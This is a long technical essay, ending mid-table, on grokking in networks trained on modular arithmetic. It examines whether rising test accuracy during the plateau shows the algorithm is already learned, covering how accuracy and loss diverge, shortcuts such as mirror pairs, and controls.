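# Do early gains in test accuracy show that a network has learned the algorithm before grokking?

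## Grokking and the claim about early accuracy gains

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training examples early, does badly on all other examples for a long time, and then comes to answer those correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues named the pattern in *Grokking* (2022) after seeing it in small networks that filled in tables of arithmetic. The word comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used "grok" to mean understand completely. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the OpenAI team discovered the pattern by accident when a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run that had apparently finished learning. Automatic tests later showed that the network had become accurate on sums outside its training data.

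Before grokking, a network's accuracy on unseen examples may rise slowly while the network still performs badly by other measures. One possible explanation is that the network has already learned the rule and something is hiding it.

### Tables, accuracy and loss

Addition modulo p is addition on a clock with p hours. The result is the remainder when the ordinary sum is divided by p, so 3 plus 4 is 2 modulo 5. There are 25 pairs of numbers to add modulo 5, and seven of the answers are missing from the table below.

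| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The network learns from the 18 filled cells, which are the training set. The seven question marks are the test set (called the "validation set" in many papers), used only to check the network. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku. The task is harder than it looks because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 3 comes after 2.

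Real experiments use bigger tables, usually with a prime p. Modulo 97, the table has 9,409 pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of them, 1,882 pairs, because networks trained on more generalise without the delay.

Test accuracy is the share of held-out cells that the network fills in correctly. A network that guessed uniformly would score 1/p on average. This chance level is 20% for the small table and about 1% for modulo 97.

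To answer, the network computes a raw score for every possible answer, called a logit, and the highest logit wins. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Training does not work on accuracy directly. It lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for logits f and right answer y is

$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_c e^{f_c} - f_y .$$

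The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Suppose that for the pair (3, 4) in the small table, the network gives the right answer, 2, a logit of 3 and every other answer a logit of 0. The loss is then 0.18. If a wrong answer gets the logit of 3 instead, the loss is 3.18, and if that logit rises to 10, the loss is 10. A network with no preference has a loss of log 5, or 1.61, so a confident mistake produces a much higher loss than having no preference. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so test accuracy and test loss can rise together.

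The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight in the network slightly at each training step. With a common setting (learning rate 0.001, decay 1), each weight shrinks by 0.1% per step, so a weight with no other updates would halve in about 700 steps. Weight decay penalises solutions that need large weights, and most accounts of grokking give it a leading role.

### The original experiment

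The best-known run in Power and colleagues' paper used division rather than addition. Modulo 97, a divided by b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on a random half of the division table and kept the other half for validation. The network had roughly 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings.

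Training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalisation up to 100,000 steps, and validation accuracy came close to perfect only near 1,000,000 steps. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) shows the same order of events in a simpler network, where test loss peaks right before generalisation begins.

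This run used no weight decay, although most of the paper's other experiments did. Power and colleagues left it out to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The final climb fell somewhere in the last nine-tenths of the run, though it looks sudden on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. Papers on grokking often use "sudden" to mean sudden relative to the wait before the climb.

The delay also depends on how little training data the network has. Power and colleagues found that, for all the operations they tried, networks typically generalised late when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed them to generalise at all. In a related task, composing permutations of five objects, they trained networks on about 25–30% of the data and found that removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the training and validation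 curves tended to move together.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the inference from early accuracy gains runs as follows.

1. Test accuracy rises during the plateau, the stretch of training between fitting the training data and the sharp improvement on test data.
2. Only learned structure, some regularity of the task that the network has picked up, can cause such a rise.
3. That structure is the algorithm the network uses at the end of training.
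4. So the network learns the algorithm before its test loss drops.

Separate evidence gives the conclusion serious support, which probably explains much of the argument's appeal. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 from 30% of the addition table. They found that it adds by turning numbers into rotations around a circle, then measured how far this mechanism had developed at each point in training. They divide the run into memorisation (up to epoch 1,400, where an epoch is one pass through the training data), circuit formation (to 9,400) and cleanup (to 14,000). Test loss falls suddenly only during cleanup, when weight decay removes what the network had memorised.

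But this evidence came from inside the network and doesn't depend on premise 1. Test loss was flat while the circuit formed, and Nanda and colleagues say only that test accuracy was low until around epoch 10,000. Citing their work can support the conclusion of the four-step argument, but premises 2 and 3 still need a separate defence.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean that part of the algorithm is forming during the plateau (the weak reading), or that the algorithm is already complete but hidden by a memorising component, which fits the training examples one by one and adds noise to every other answer (the strong reading). Nanda and colleagues' wording allows both. In their abstract they describe a "gradual amplification of structured mechanisms", while in their account of the phases the circuit forms "well before" grokking occurs. Their measurements seem to fit the weak reading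 better, since the loss computed from the circuit's contribution alone kept falling during cleanup. This isn't decisive, because a finished circuit's loss can also fall just because its logits grow.

Later writers disagree. In the account given by *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the circuit grows gradually through the plateau and is complete around the time test accuracy jumps. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, comes much closer to the strong reading, concluding that grokking sharpens algorithmic structure "that was already there". He trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97 and saved each when it reached 99% training accuracy. He then extracted the dominant wave frequencies and phases from the saved weights and built a new network from ideal waves with the same frequencies and phases.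 The new network answered about 85% of the validation pairs correctly. The same procedure applied to random weights gave chance-level accuracy, so the structure did not come from the procedure alone. But 85% falls short of a complete algorithm, and the rebuilt network is cleaner than the one training produced.

An early rise in test accuracy reflects the memorising component getting weaker if the algorithm is already complete, but it may reflect the algorithm's growth if the algorithm is still forming. The accuracy curve looks the same in both cases, so the strong reading requires another kind of evidence. For the weak reading, premise 3 only has to be that the structure behind the gain is part of the final algorithm.

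### How often does test accuracy rise during the plateau?

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and there is little published evidence on it. Few papers give plateau accuracy as a number. Most show a curve and describe it in a phrase, usually to the effect that little changes. Google PAIR, a research group that published an interactive explainer on grokking, calls test accuracy before the rise "essentially random". 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public release of two complete training runs, describes test accuracy as "near chance" for thousands of epochs. In its modulo 113 run, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136 and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. The release includes accuracy for every epoch, so readers can plot the exact shape of both plateaus.

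The largest set of flat plateaus comes from *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026), which analysed 70 baseline runs on three tasks. Test accuracy stayed at chance through the plateau in every run. Lin and Wang selected runs for having a flat plateau, so these runs provide little evidence of how common flat plateaus are. They also define the plateau as ending when test accuracy exceeds chance, which makes premise 1 false by definition. Under the definition in step 1 above, premise 1 could be true or false.

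Swaroop is one of the few to report actual figures. Just after fitting, validation accuracy averaged 0.0000 over 15 runs. The networks averaged fewer than one correct answer on about 6,586 validation pairs, where a uniform guesser would get about 68 right. So a freshly fitted network can be well below chance, and its test accuracy could rise from zero to 1% without beating a guesser. To support the argument, accuracy has to rise above chance (1/p), but not by much. On a test set of this size, a uniform guesser's score has a standard deviation of only about 0.12 percentage points, so even 2% would be hard to attribute to luck.

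Test accuracy sometimes climbs more slowly. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed beforehand. In every run, the network kept all its training pairs correct and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to at least 90%. There is no standard rule for deciding whether this is a plateau with rising accuracy or a drawn-out transition. The shape of these curves also may not carry over to ordinary training, because the training method was unusual in moving the weights a fixed distance at every step, apart from weight decay, however small the gradient.

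Definitions of grokking make the gap in the evidence worse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking when training accuracy reaches 100% and test accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 epochs later. Runs could meet this definition whether test accuracy climbed steadily or stayed at chance until just before the threshold. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) records when validation accuracy first exceeds 0%, which can result from a single lucky answer. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of a transformer with 12,000 parameters, requires only a best held-out accuracy of 70%. In its runs, training accuracy led held-out accuracy by a few tenths at most during the transition, without a long interval of memorisation, so there was hardly a plateau during which held-out accuracy could rise.

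Selection probably also favors flat plateaus in published examples. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers tend to consider a run more "grokking-like" the longer the gap and the more abrupt the jump. A run with a slow climb is a poorer illustration, and is presumably less likely to appear in a figure. Flat plateaus are clearly common among showcase runs with little training data, but because of this selection, the frequency of rising ones is unknown.

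## Why test accuracy and test loss can move apart

If test accuracy climbs during a run's plateau, test loss may stay high or even rise, as it did in Power and colleagues' division run. The two curves can move apart simply because of how accuracy and loss are calculated, whatever the network has learned. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the network already has the rule and that remnants of memorisation are keeping the loss high, though that may be true in a given case.

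### One margin, two measures

Both measures depend on the margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. Accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive, but for the loss, size matters too. When there are only two possible answers, an example with margin m has a loss of

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

The loss on an example is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a margin of zero and almost exactly 10 at a margin of −10. When the network is confidently wrong, the loss grows without limit, roughly in proportion to how negative the margin is, whereas going from barely right to completely certain lowers the loss by at most 0.69.

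Here are ten test items at an earlier and a later point in training. The last row shows the later point with every logit divided by 5.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1, by 2 | 9, by 10 | 10% | 9.0 |
| Later | 3, by 2 | 7, by 15 | 30% | 10.5 |
| Later, logits divided by 5 | 3, by 0.4 | 7, by 3 | 30% | 2.3 |

Between the first two rows, two items go from wrong to right, which triples accuracy and takes about 20 off the total loss. But the loss rises by 5 on each of the seven items that stay wrong, which adds 35, so the total loss still goes up.

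No answer changes between the last two rows, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The loss on each of the three right answers rises from 0.13 to 0.51, while the loss on each wrong answer falls from 15 to about 3. Dividing by 1,000 instead of 5 would bring the mean loss down to 0.70, with accuracy still at 30%. So a large fall in test loss does not by itself show that the network can answer anything new. Step 4 of the argument dates the learning of the algorithm relative to the drop in test loss, but part of that drop could come from the network becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

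Shrinking weights can have this effect. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer network in which multiplying every weight by some number multiplies the logits by the cube of that number, so shrinking all the weights by 42% divides the logits by about 5. Real weight decay is less simple, because uniform shrinkage also raises the training loss, and the gradient updates then counteract the shrinkage.

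With p possible answers instead of two, the loss at margin m lies between log(1 + e^(−m)) and log(1 + (p − 1)e^(−m)), depending on how many wrong answers are close to the best one. Two useful limits follow:

- A wrong answer always costs at least log 2, so the share of wrong answers can't exceed the mean loss divided by 0.69. A mean test loss of 0.07 allows at most about 10% errors.
- A right answer never costs more than log p, which is 4.57 for addition modulo 97. A mean test loss above that means that some answers are wrong, but not how many. A single item in 1,000 that is wrong by 10,000 is enough for a mean loss of 10.

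Low loss therefore guarantees high accuracy, but high loss guarantees very little about accuracy.

### The same split in ordinary training

Test accuracy and test loss can also move apart outside grokking. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, test error and test loss both dropped immediately. The loss then rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. To correct overconfidence, they used temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen using held-out data. This is the division in the last row of the table.

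*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling when comparing models, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends. The same correction would make sense for successive snapshots of a grokking run. If test loss still falls from one snapshot to the next when each is scaled by its own best temperature, a change in the scale of the logits doesn't fully explain the fall.

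Accuracy and loss can also keep moving apart indefinitely. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for linear classifiers trained without weight decay on perfectly separable data. During training, the weight vector turns towards a fixed direction while its length grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Only the direction affects which class the classifier predicts. If the limiting direction puts even one validation item on the wrong side, that item's margin becomes more negative as the length grows, and validation loss grows at least logarithmically.

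Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs. From epoch 50 to epoch 4,000, validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, though not steadily, while validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the norm of the last layer's weights doubled. If wrong answers accounted for all of the loss, the average loss per wrong answer rose from 4.2 to 13.3. Soudry and colleagues recommend using validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop training. Their theorem applies only loosely to grokking, since most grokking experiments use weight decay, which limits how long the weights keep growing.

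Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found that test accuracy and test loss can move apart in a model that does grok. Their classifier sees one informative coordinate and d noisy ones, and has N training examples. Its test accuracy depends only on the ratio of the informative coordinate's weight to the length of the noise weight vector, while its test loss also depends on the overall size of the weights. When d/N is below one half, accuracy and loss both eventually become perfect, but the time this takes grows without limit as d/N approaches one half. Above one half, the informative weight and the noise weights grow together, so accuracy settles permanently above chance but below 100%, and test loss rises forever.

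### When accuracy is the later signal

Test loss can also fall a long way before test accuracy rises. Suppose that, for one test pair in addition modulo 97, one wrong answer has a logit of 12 and all other answers, including the right one, have a logit of 0. The loss on this pair is 12. If the right answer's logit rises to 11, the loss falls to 1.3 and the right answer moves into second place, but the network still gets the pair wrong. Accuracy on this pair changes only when the right answer's logit passes 12. If most test pairs are in this position, test accuracy can stay at zero during nearly all of the improvement in loss.

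Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, work out a case of this kind exactly. Each input to their model has one weak "core" feature that always gives the right label, plus many noise features that have nothing to do with the label but can help to fit the training examples. Test accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta}{\lVert w \rVert}\right),$$

where θ is the strength of the model's use of the core feature (1 when fully learned, without weight decay), ‖w‖ is the length of the noise weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach 95% accuracy, θ has to be 1.64 times ‖w‖. So if θ has already reached 0.9 and the noise weights have length 1, accuracy is only 82%, and the noise weights must shrink to 0.55 before it reaches 95%.

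How long this takes depends on the amount of data. When there are nearly as many noise features as training examples (395 and 400 in one of Gning and Dohmatob's experiments), the noise weights adjust very slowly, and the core feature can be almost fully learned well before accuracy reaches its target. This shows that the order of events required by the strong reading is possible: the useful part is nearly complete while noise from fitting the training set still keeps accuracy down. However, the input in their model already contains the core feature, so the model only has to increase the weight on it. A network learning modular addition has to build its features first, a step their model leaves out.

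### Grokking in loss and grokking in accuracy

Because test accuracy and test loss can move apart, a run can grok by one measure and not by the other. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) define both cases in an appendix to *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In "grokking in loss", training loss falls at first and test loss falls only later. In "grokking in accuracy", test accuracy rises sharply long after training accuracy does.

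They plot both for a single run of a two-layer network learning modular addition without weight decay. They trained it on squared error rather than cross-entropy, so the exact numbers aren't comparable with those above. Training accuracy became perfect at about 2,000 epochs, when training loss was about 0.06. Test loss fell below that value at 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, when test accuracy rose. Before that, test loss had been changing while test accuracy stayed flat, because accuracy was already zero and could not fall further.

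Kumar and colleagues conclude that grokking in loss implies grokking in accuracy, but that the reverse doesn't hold. They support the second claim with a regression task in which a network predicts a number, and the prediction counts as correct if it is within some threshold of the target. The same run seems to grok under some thresholds and not under others, while its training and test losses fall together throughout.

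The first half of the conclusion looks too strong. Once test loss becomes very low, accuracy must be high, but grokking in accuracy also requires accuracy to have been low beforehand, which a high loss doesn't ensure. Mohamadi and colleagues' theory of modular addition has the same gap. They proved that a broad class of methods, which approximates networks early in training, must have a large squared error on the whole addition table unless it trains on a constant fraction of the table. They note that this doesn't imply many wrong answers, and leave a bound on wrong answers as an open problem.

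Ziming Liu (2026) gives a counterexample in *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy*. Liu trained a small image network for 100 steps on 512 artificial pictures, using three levels of pixel noise. Each picture showed a blurred spot whose position determined which of ten classes it belonged to. At the two lower noise levels, the loss curves clearly showed delayed generalisation. The accuracy curves showed no significant delay at any level; the only delay, at the middle level, was small. At the highest level, the network never generalised perfectly.

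A few confident errors could produce this result. If 5 of 512 test pictures are misclassified by a margin of 50, they add about 0.5 to the mean loss while accuracy stays at 99%. Liu tracked loss and accuracy but not margins, so it isn't clear whether this happened. The experiment was also quick, an AI agent generated part of the write-up, and Liu notes that the code still has a bug. But the arithmetic shows that grokking in accuracy and grokking in loss can occur separately, so the general point doesn't depend on this run.

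### How much of the suddenness comes from the metric?

If accuracy depends on crossing a threshold, a smooth underlying improvement can look sudden. Some researchers think this explains much of what is striking about grokking. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* endorses a version of this explanation and connects it with a similar dispute about large language models, whose "emergent" abilities may seem to appear abruptly because of all-or-nothing scoring.

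Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, make the case with a model that they can solve exactly. A linear "student" learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed linear "teacher", and an answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. With test loss L, test accuracy is then

$$\operatorname{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function from statistics. Late in training the loss falls roughly exponentially, so the rows below, each with a tenth of the loss of the row before, are about equally far apart in time.

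| Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 ε | 2.5% |
| 100 ε | 8% |
| 10 ε | 25% |
| ε | 68% |
| 0.1 ε | 99.8% |

Accuracy rises slowly and then quickly, though nothing changes in the student when its loss passes ε. Levi and colleagues call grokking in this setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". The early rise in the table from 2.5% to 8% reflects real progress, since the student is steadily getting closer to the teacher. But at 8% the loss is still 1,000 times what it will be at 99.8%, which suggests the student has only partly learned the solution.

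In networks that choose among answers, the threshold is a margin of zero, and the shape of the accuracy curve depends on how widely the margins are spread. Suppose that test margins follow a bell curve whose average rises steadily from −20 to 20 over 40,000 steps. Accuracy then climbs from 2% to 98% in 8,000 steps if the standard deviation is 2, but takes all 40,000 if it is 10. The average improves at the same speed in both cases, so a slow early rise may only mean that some test items are much easier for the network than others. Real accuracy curves are often roughly S-shaped too. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits the same S-shaped function to training and test accuracy, and suggests that a widespread S-shape might point to a threshold mechanism like the one in Levi and colleagues' model.

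I think the objection succeeds against the idea that a jump in accuracy must mark a moment of understanding.

It leaves other things unexplained, including the delay. In the linear model, test loss lags behind training loss because the gradients come only from the training examples. With 0.9 input dimensions per training example, test loss late in training is about 380 times the training loss. Changing ε moves both accuracy curves but can't remove the gap between the losses.

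The threshold also doesn't explain runs in which test loss itself falls suddenly, as it did during the cleanup phase of Nanda and colleagues' modulo 113 run, because cross-entropy has no threshold at a margin of zero. The sum of squared weights also dropped sharply in that phase, so smaller logits may explain some of the fall in loss, but not all of it. The trained network's test loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which requires an average margin of at least 15, and rescaling the logits can't make a negative margin positive. Nanda and colleagues add that finding a smooth metric doesn't explain a sudden change in another metric either. Language models' benchmark performance can jump as they get larger while their cross-entropy improves smoothly, and the smooth curve doesn't show why the jump happens.

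*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends that grokking experiments report cross-entropy and margins along with accuracy. When accuracy rises slowly during the plateau, the full distribution of test margins would be more informative than any average. Accuracy could go from 1% to 5% because all the margins are rising slowly and the highest few have passed zero. It could also increase because the margins for 4% of the test pairs have risen far above zero while the rest have stayed where they were, which would suggest that the network has found something that works only for those pairs.

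## What else can raise test accuracy during the plateau

According to Premise 2 of the argument, only learned structure can raise test accuracy during the plateau. Luck is the obvious alternative, but simple arithmetic mostly rules it out. Random splits pose a harder problem because they leave many test pairs closely related to training pairs, so a network can get some of them right after learning very little about addition.

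### Luck

Nanda and colleagues work modulo 113 and train on 30% of the table, which gives 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) uses splits of this size to examine a pure lookup table, which stores the training answers and scores all possible answers equally on any other pair. If the lookup table breaks ties at random, its expected test accuracy is 1/113, or 0.885%, which is about 79 right answers. The standard error is √(0.00885 × 0.99115 / 8,939), or about 0.1 percentage points. An accuracy of 2% is therefore about 11 standard errors above chance, which makes it as hard to attribute to luck here as on Swaroop's test set.

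Two effects make high accuracy by chance slightly more likely, but neither comes close to explaining 2%. If a guesser's accuracy is measured 10,000 times, the highest value should be about 1.3%. And if a network always gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer, many of its lucky hits come in pairs, which raises the standard error to about 0.13 points.

A test accuracy of 2% is only 179 right answers, 100 more than guessing would give. About 158 of the test pairs contain a zero, so a network that had learned only that adding zero changes nothing, and guessed on the rest, would score 2.6%. A rise to 2% is a real effect, but it could come from learning a fact about one symbol out of 113.

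### The mirror-pair shortcut

The order of the numbers doesn't matter in addition, so the two sums in a mirror pair, (a, b) and (b, a), have the same answer. In the earlier table modulo 5, this is enough to fill three of the seven missing cells (0 + 2, 3 + 0 and 3 + 4), because the mirror of each is in the training set.

Researchers usually draw the training set at random, treating (a, b) and (b, a) as separate examples. If the training set is a fraction f of the table, it contains the mirrors of about a fraction f of the test pairs. (The exact share is slightly lower because pairs like (3, 3) are their own mirrors.) A memoriser that ignores order gets all of these right and guesses on the rest, so its test accuracy is about

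$$f + \frac{1-f}{p}.$$

A network that can't add can still get some test pairs right if it has memorised the training answers and treats a + b and b + a alike. For addition modulo 113, its test accuracy would be about 30% when f, the fraction of pairs used for training, is 0.3, and about 50% when f is 0.5.

If a network learns commutativity (the rule that order doesn't matter) during training, premise 2 arguably still holds, since commutativity is a regularity of the task. But premise 3 becomes weaker, because commutativity is far from the algorithm that the network uses at the end.

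Some networks, though, don't have to learn that (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer. The fully connected networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* receive the sum of the two numbers' embeddings, the vectors that represent the numbers, so both orders give the same input. Once one of these networks has memorised its training set, 20% of the table modulo 97, it also gets right the roughly 1,490 of 7,527 test pairs whose reversed versions were in that set. The appropriate baseline for these networks is therefore about 21% rather than 1%, and premise 2 is false for them because memorisation alone raises test accuracy to that level.

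Transformers don't have this symmetry built in, but they can learn it easily. A transformer adds a vector for each position to the number's embedding, and Power and colleagues point out that it can learn a symmetric function just by ignoring the position vectors. A network with separate input weights for the first and second number can't do this, and must learn to make the two sets of weights play the same role for each number.

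The modulo 31 networks that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained have separate weights of this kind. The training set was 80% of the table, so about 77% of the test pairs had a mirror in it. Yet test accuracy was still zero at the start of the window, so the networks weren't using the shortcut then. The shortcut also can't explain all of the later rise to 92–98%.

### Do networks use it?

The most direct evidence comes from transformers that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained with similar fixed-length updates. They scored test pairs separately by whether the mirror was in the training set. For addition modulo 113, with 20% of the table used for training, the networks got 28% of the mirrored pairs right when they first fitted all their training data, but only 0.06% of the others (medians over runs). Since about a fifth of test pairs were mirrored, overall test accuracy was about 5.7%, more than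 six times chance. A reader who saw only the overall figure could easily mistake it for early progress on addition, but the networks did much worse than guessing on pairs without a mirror in the training set.

The effect was larger modulo 61, with 33% of the table used for training. In eight of ten runs, the network reached 90% accuracy on the mirrored pairs between updates 240 and 520. When the networks had fitted their training data, at around update 600, overall test accuracy was 27–34%. On the other test pairs, the median run reached 10% accuracy at about update 1,800 and 90% at about update 5,400. So for over a thousand updates, nearly all of the network's correct test answers were on mirrored pairs.

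The other evidence is less direct, and some of it seems to point the other way.

Power and colleagues trained networks on training sets of various sizes and recorded the best validation accuracy reached within 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. Symmetric operations such as x + y and x² + y² tended to need less training data than closely related operations that depend on order, such as x − y and x² + xy + y² + x. This would be expected if networks exploit symmetry. A random 30% of the table includes at least one member of about 51% of mirror pairs, and a network that ignores order can get both members right after learning one. But these results show how well a network eventually does, not whether it gets mirrored pairs right during the plateau.

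Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, tested whether a network's answer stayed the same when they reversed a training pair. They used Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. Under standard training, the network did not satisfy the commutative law until it grokked. When they added random noise to the embeddings during training, it satisfied the law right after training accuracy reached 100%, and it generalised sooner.

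This looks like evidence against the shortcut, but the test is less sensitive to partial use than it sounds. Once the network has fitted its training data, it must give the same answer in both orders whenever both are in the training set, and also for pairs like (3, 3). This makes up about 31% of the training pairs. For the other 69%, the two answers agree exactly when the network gets the held-out mirror right. So if g is the network's accuracy on mirrored test pairs,

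$$\text{agreement} \approx 0.31 + 0.69\,g.$$

A network can gain substantial test accuracy from the commutative law without learning it as a general rule. If g were 28%, as in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's modulo 113 runs, agreement would be only 50%, and it would be fair to conclude that the network hadn't learned the law. But test accuracy would be above 8%, more than nine times chance.

In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a similar transformer, also modulo 113 and on 30% of the table, with 20 random seeds for each task. They measured how much the network's output probabilities differed between calculations that should give the same result, such as a + b and b + a, or (a + b) + c and a + (b + c). They describe three stages: memorisation, symmetry acquisition, and geometric organisation, in which the embeddings settle into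 a circular or helical shape. Runs reached perfect test accuracy once the differences fell below a threshold, though it wasn't perfectly sharp.

Hwang and Park place generalisation within the symmetry stage, not after it, and the geometry comes later. This fits reasonably well with Tan and Huang's results, because in both studies the network comes to respect the symmetries fully around the time it groks. Hwang and Park's measure can fall gradually as the output probabilities get closer, while Tan and Huang's changes only when the network's top answer does.

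The modulo 61 runs are harder to reconcile with Tan and Huang's finding. With g at 90% or more, agreement would have been very high long before the network could answer other test pairs. The two studies differ in modulus, training method and the scaling of the network's output, and it isn't clear which difference matters. For now, the safest conclusion is that some networks use the shortcut heavily during the plateau and others barely use it. A network whose test accuracy stays at chance belongs in the second group, because with 30% of the table used for training, getting even 4% of mirrored pairs right would add more than a percentage point to test accuracy.

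Both pairs of researchers also found that networks generalise faster when training rewards symmetry. Tan and Huang penalised differences between the network's logits for a training pair and for its reverse. Hwang and Park penalised violations of commutativity and associativity, and in one setting without weight decay this shortened the time to generalise by up to two orders of magnitude. They interpret their results as evidence that symmetry plays a causal role in grokking. These experiments show that learning the symmetries helps, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary training because the penalty provides extra information. In Tan and Huang's version, pushing the logits for a held-out pair (b, a) towards those for a memorised (a, b) is much like training on (b, a) with its correct answer.

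### What happens without mirror pairs

Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, kept only one order of each pair, so the network could not use the shortcut of answering a test pair from the same pair in reverse order in the training set. Their network had separate inputs for the two numbers, and they trained it on half of the remaining data. Its test accuracy modulo 53 peaked at 85%, so it must have generalised in some other way.

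Removing mirror pairs also leaves the network with fewer distinct sums to learn from, so the missing 15% may not measure the shortcut's contribution. A random half of the full table has 1,404 pairs and covers about 1,060 distinct sums, counting a + b and b + a as one. Half of the reduced table covers only about 715. When Salah and Yevick raised the training share to 80%, which gives about 1,145 distinct sums, the network generalised. They also trained on half of a larger table, modulo 75, which restored the number of training pairs to about 1,425. Test accuracy improved substantially but did not reach 100%. The training set still covered only half of the distinct sums in the table, compared with about three quarters in the original experiment.

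Other experiments suggest that the number of distinct sums is what matters. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that this number seemed to determine when accuracy on pairs without a mirror began to rise. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) kept mirror pairs on the same side of an even split modulo 97, and validation accuracy stayed low. So mirror pairs give the network easy test items early on, and an order-blind network may also find the full rule sooner because each training example also covers its mirror.

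Salah and Yevick then removed pairs whose numbers differ by 1, 2, 5 or 8. Removing them from the full table did not affect grokking. When they also removed mirror pairs, the network no longer grokked after training on half of the data, but it reached 98.4% accuracy after training on 80%.

### Other partial regularities

Associativity, the rule that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), is much more powerful than commutativity. In the addition table modulo 5, the missing answer to 0 + 2 follows from three filled cells. Since 2 + 3 is 0, the sum 0 + 2 equals (2 + 3) + 2, which by associativity equals 2 + (3 + 2). Since 3 + 2 is also 0, this is 2 + 0, and the third filled cell gives 2.

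For addition modulo 113, each test pair has 112 such chains. If 30% of the table is used for training, the probability that all three facts in a given chain are in the training set is 0.3³, or 2.7%. At least one chain is therefore complete for about 95% of test pairs, whereas commutativity helps with only 30%. A network that could use a few of these chains might score well above chance without having a general method of addition. Hwang and Park's measure also covers associativity. A network that has memorised the training set and respects associativity everywhere has nearly solved the task, so test accuracy should be expected to rise in their results as violations disappear.

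Some tasks also have a coarse version that is easier than the full one. If the modulus is 20, a network could learn only each answer's remainder modulo 5. This would leave four candidates out of 20, so it would score 25% instead of the 5% expected by chance. Salah and Yevick found that the weights of a network trained modulo 20 formed five clusters of four, but these patterns appeared only some time after grokking. Tasks with a prime modulus, which most experiments use, have no exact coarse version of this kind. Composing permutations of five objects does have one, because each permutation is either odd or even and the parity of a composition depends only on the parities of its parts. A network that had learned only parity would score 1 in 60, twice the 1 in 120 expected by chance.

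These examples are possible causes of early gains, not documented ones. A partly formed Fourier circuit, the wave-based mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found, could also raise test accuracy slightly. Of these explanations, it is the most favourable to the original argument.

### Controls

The simplest control is to score mirrored and unmirrored test pairs separately, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did. This requires only the network's predictions and the original split, so researchers can apply it to old runs if they saved checkpoints. These are the test accuracies to expect modulo 113 with 30% of the table for training:

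| What the network can do | All test pairs | Mirror in training set | Mirror not in training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess uniformly | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Add zero, and guess otherwise | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Memorise while ignoring order | 30% | 100% | 0.9% |
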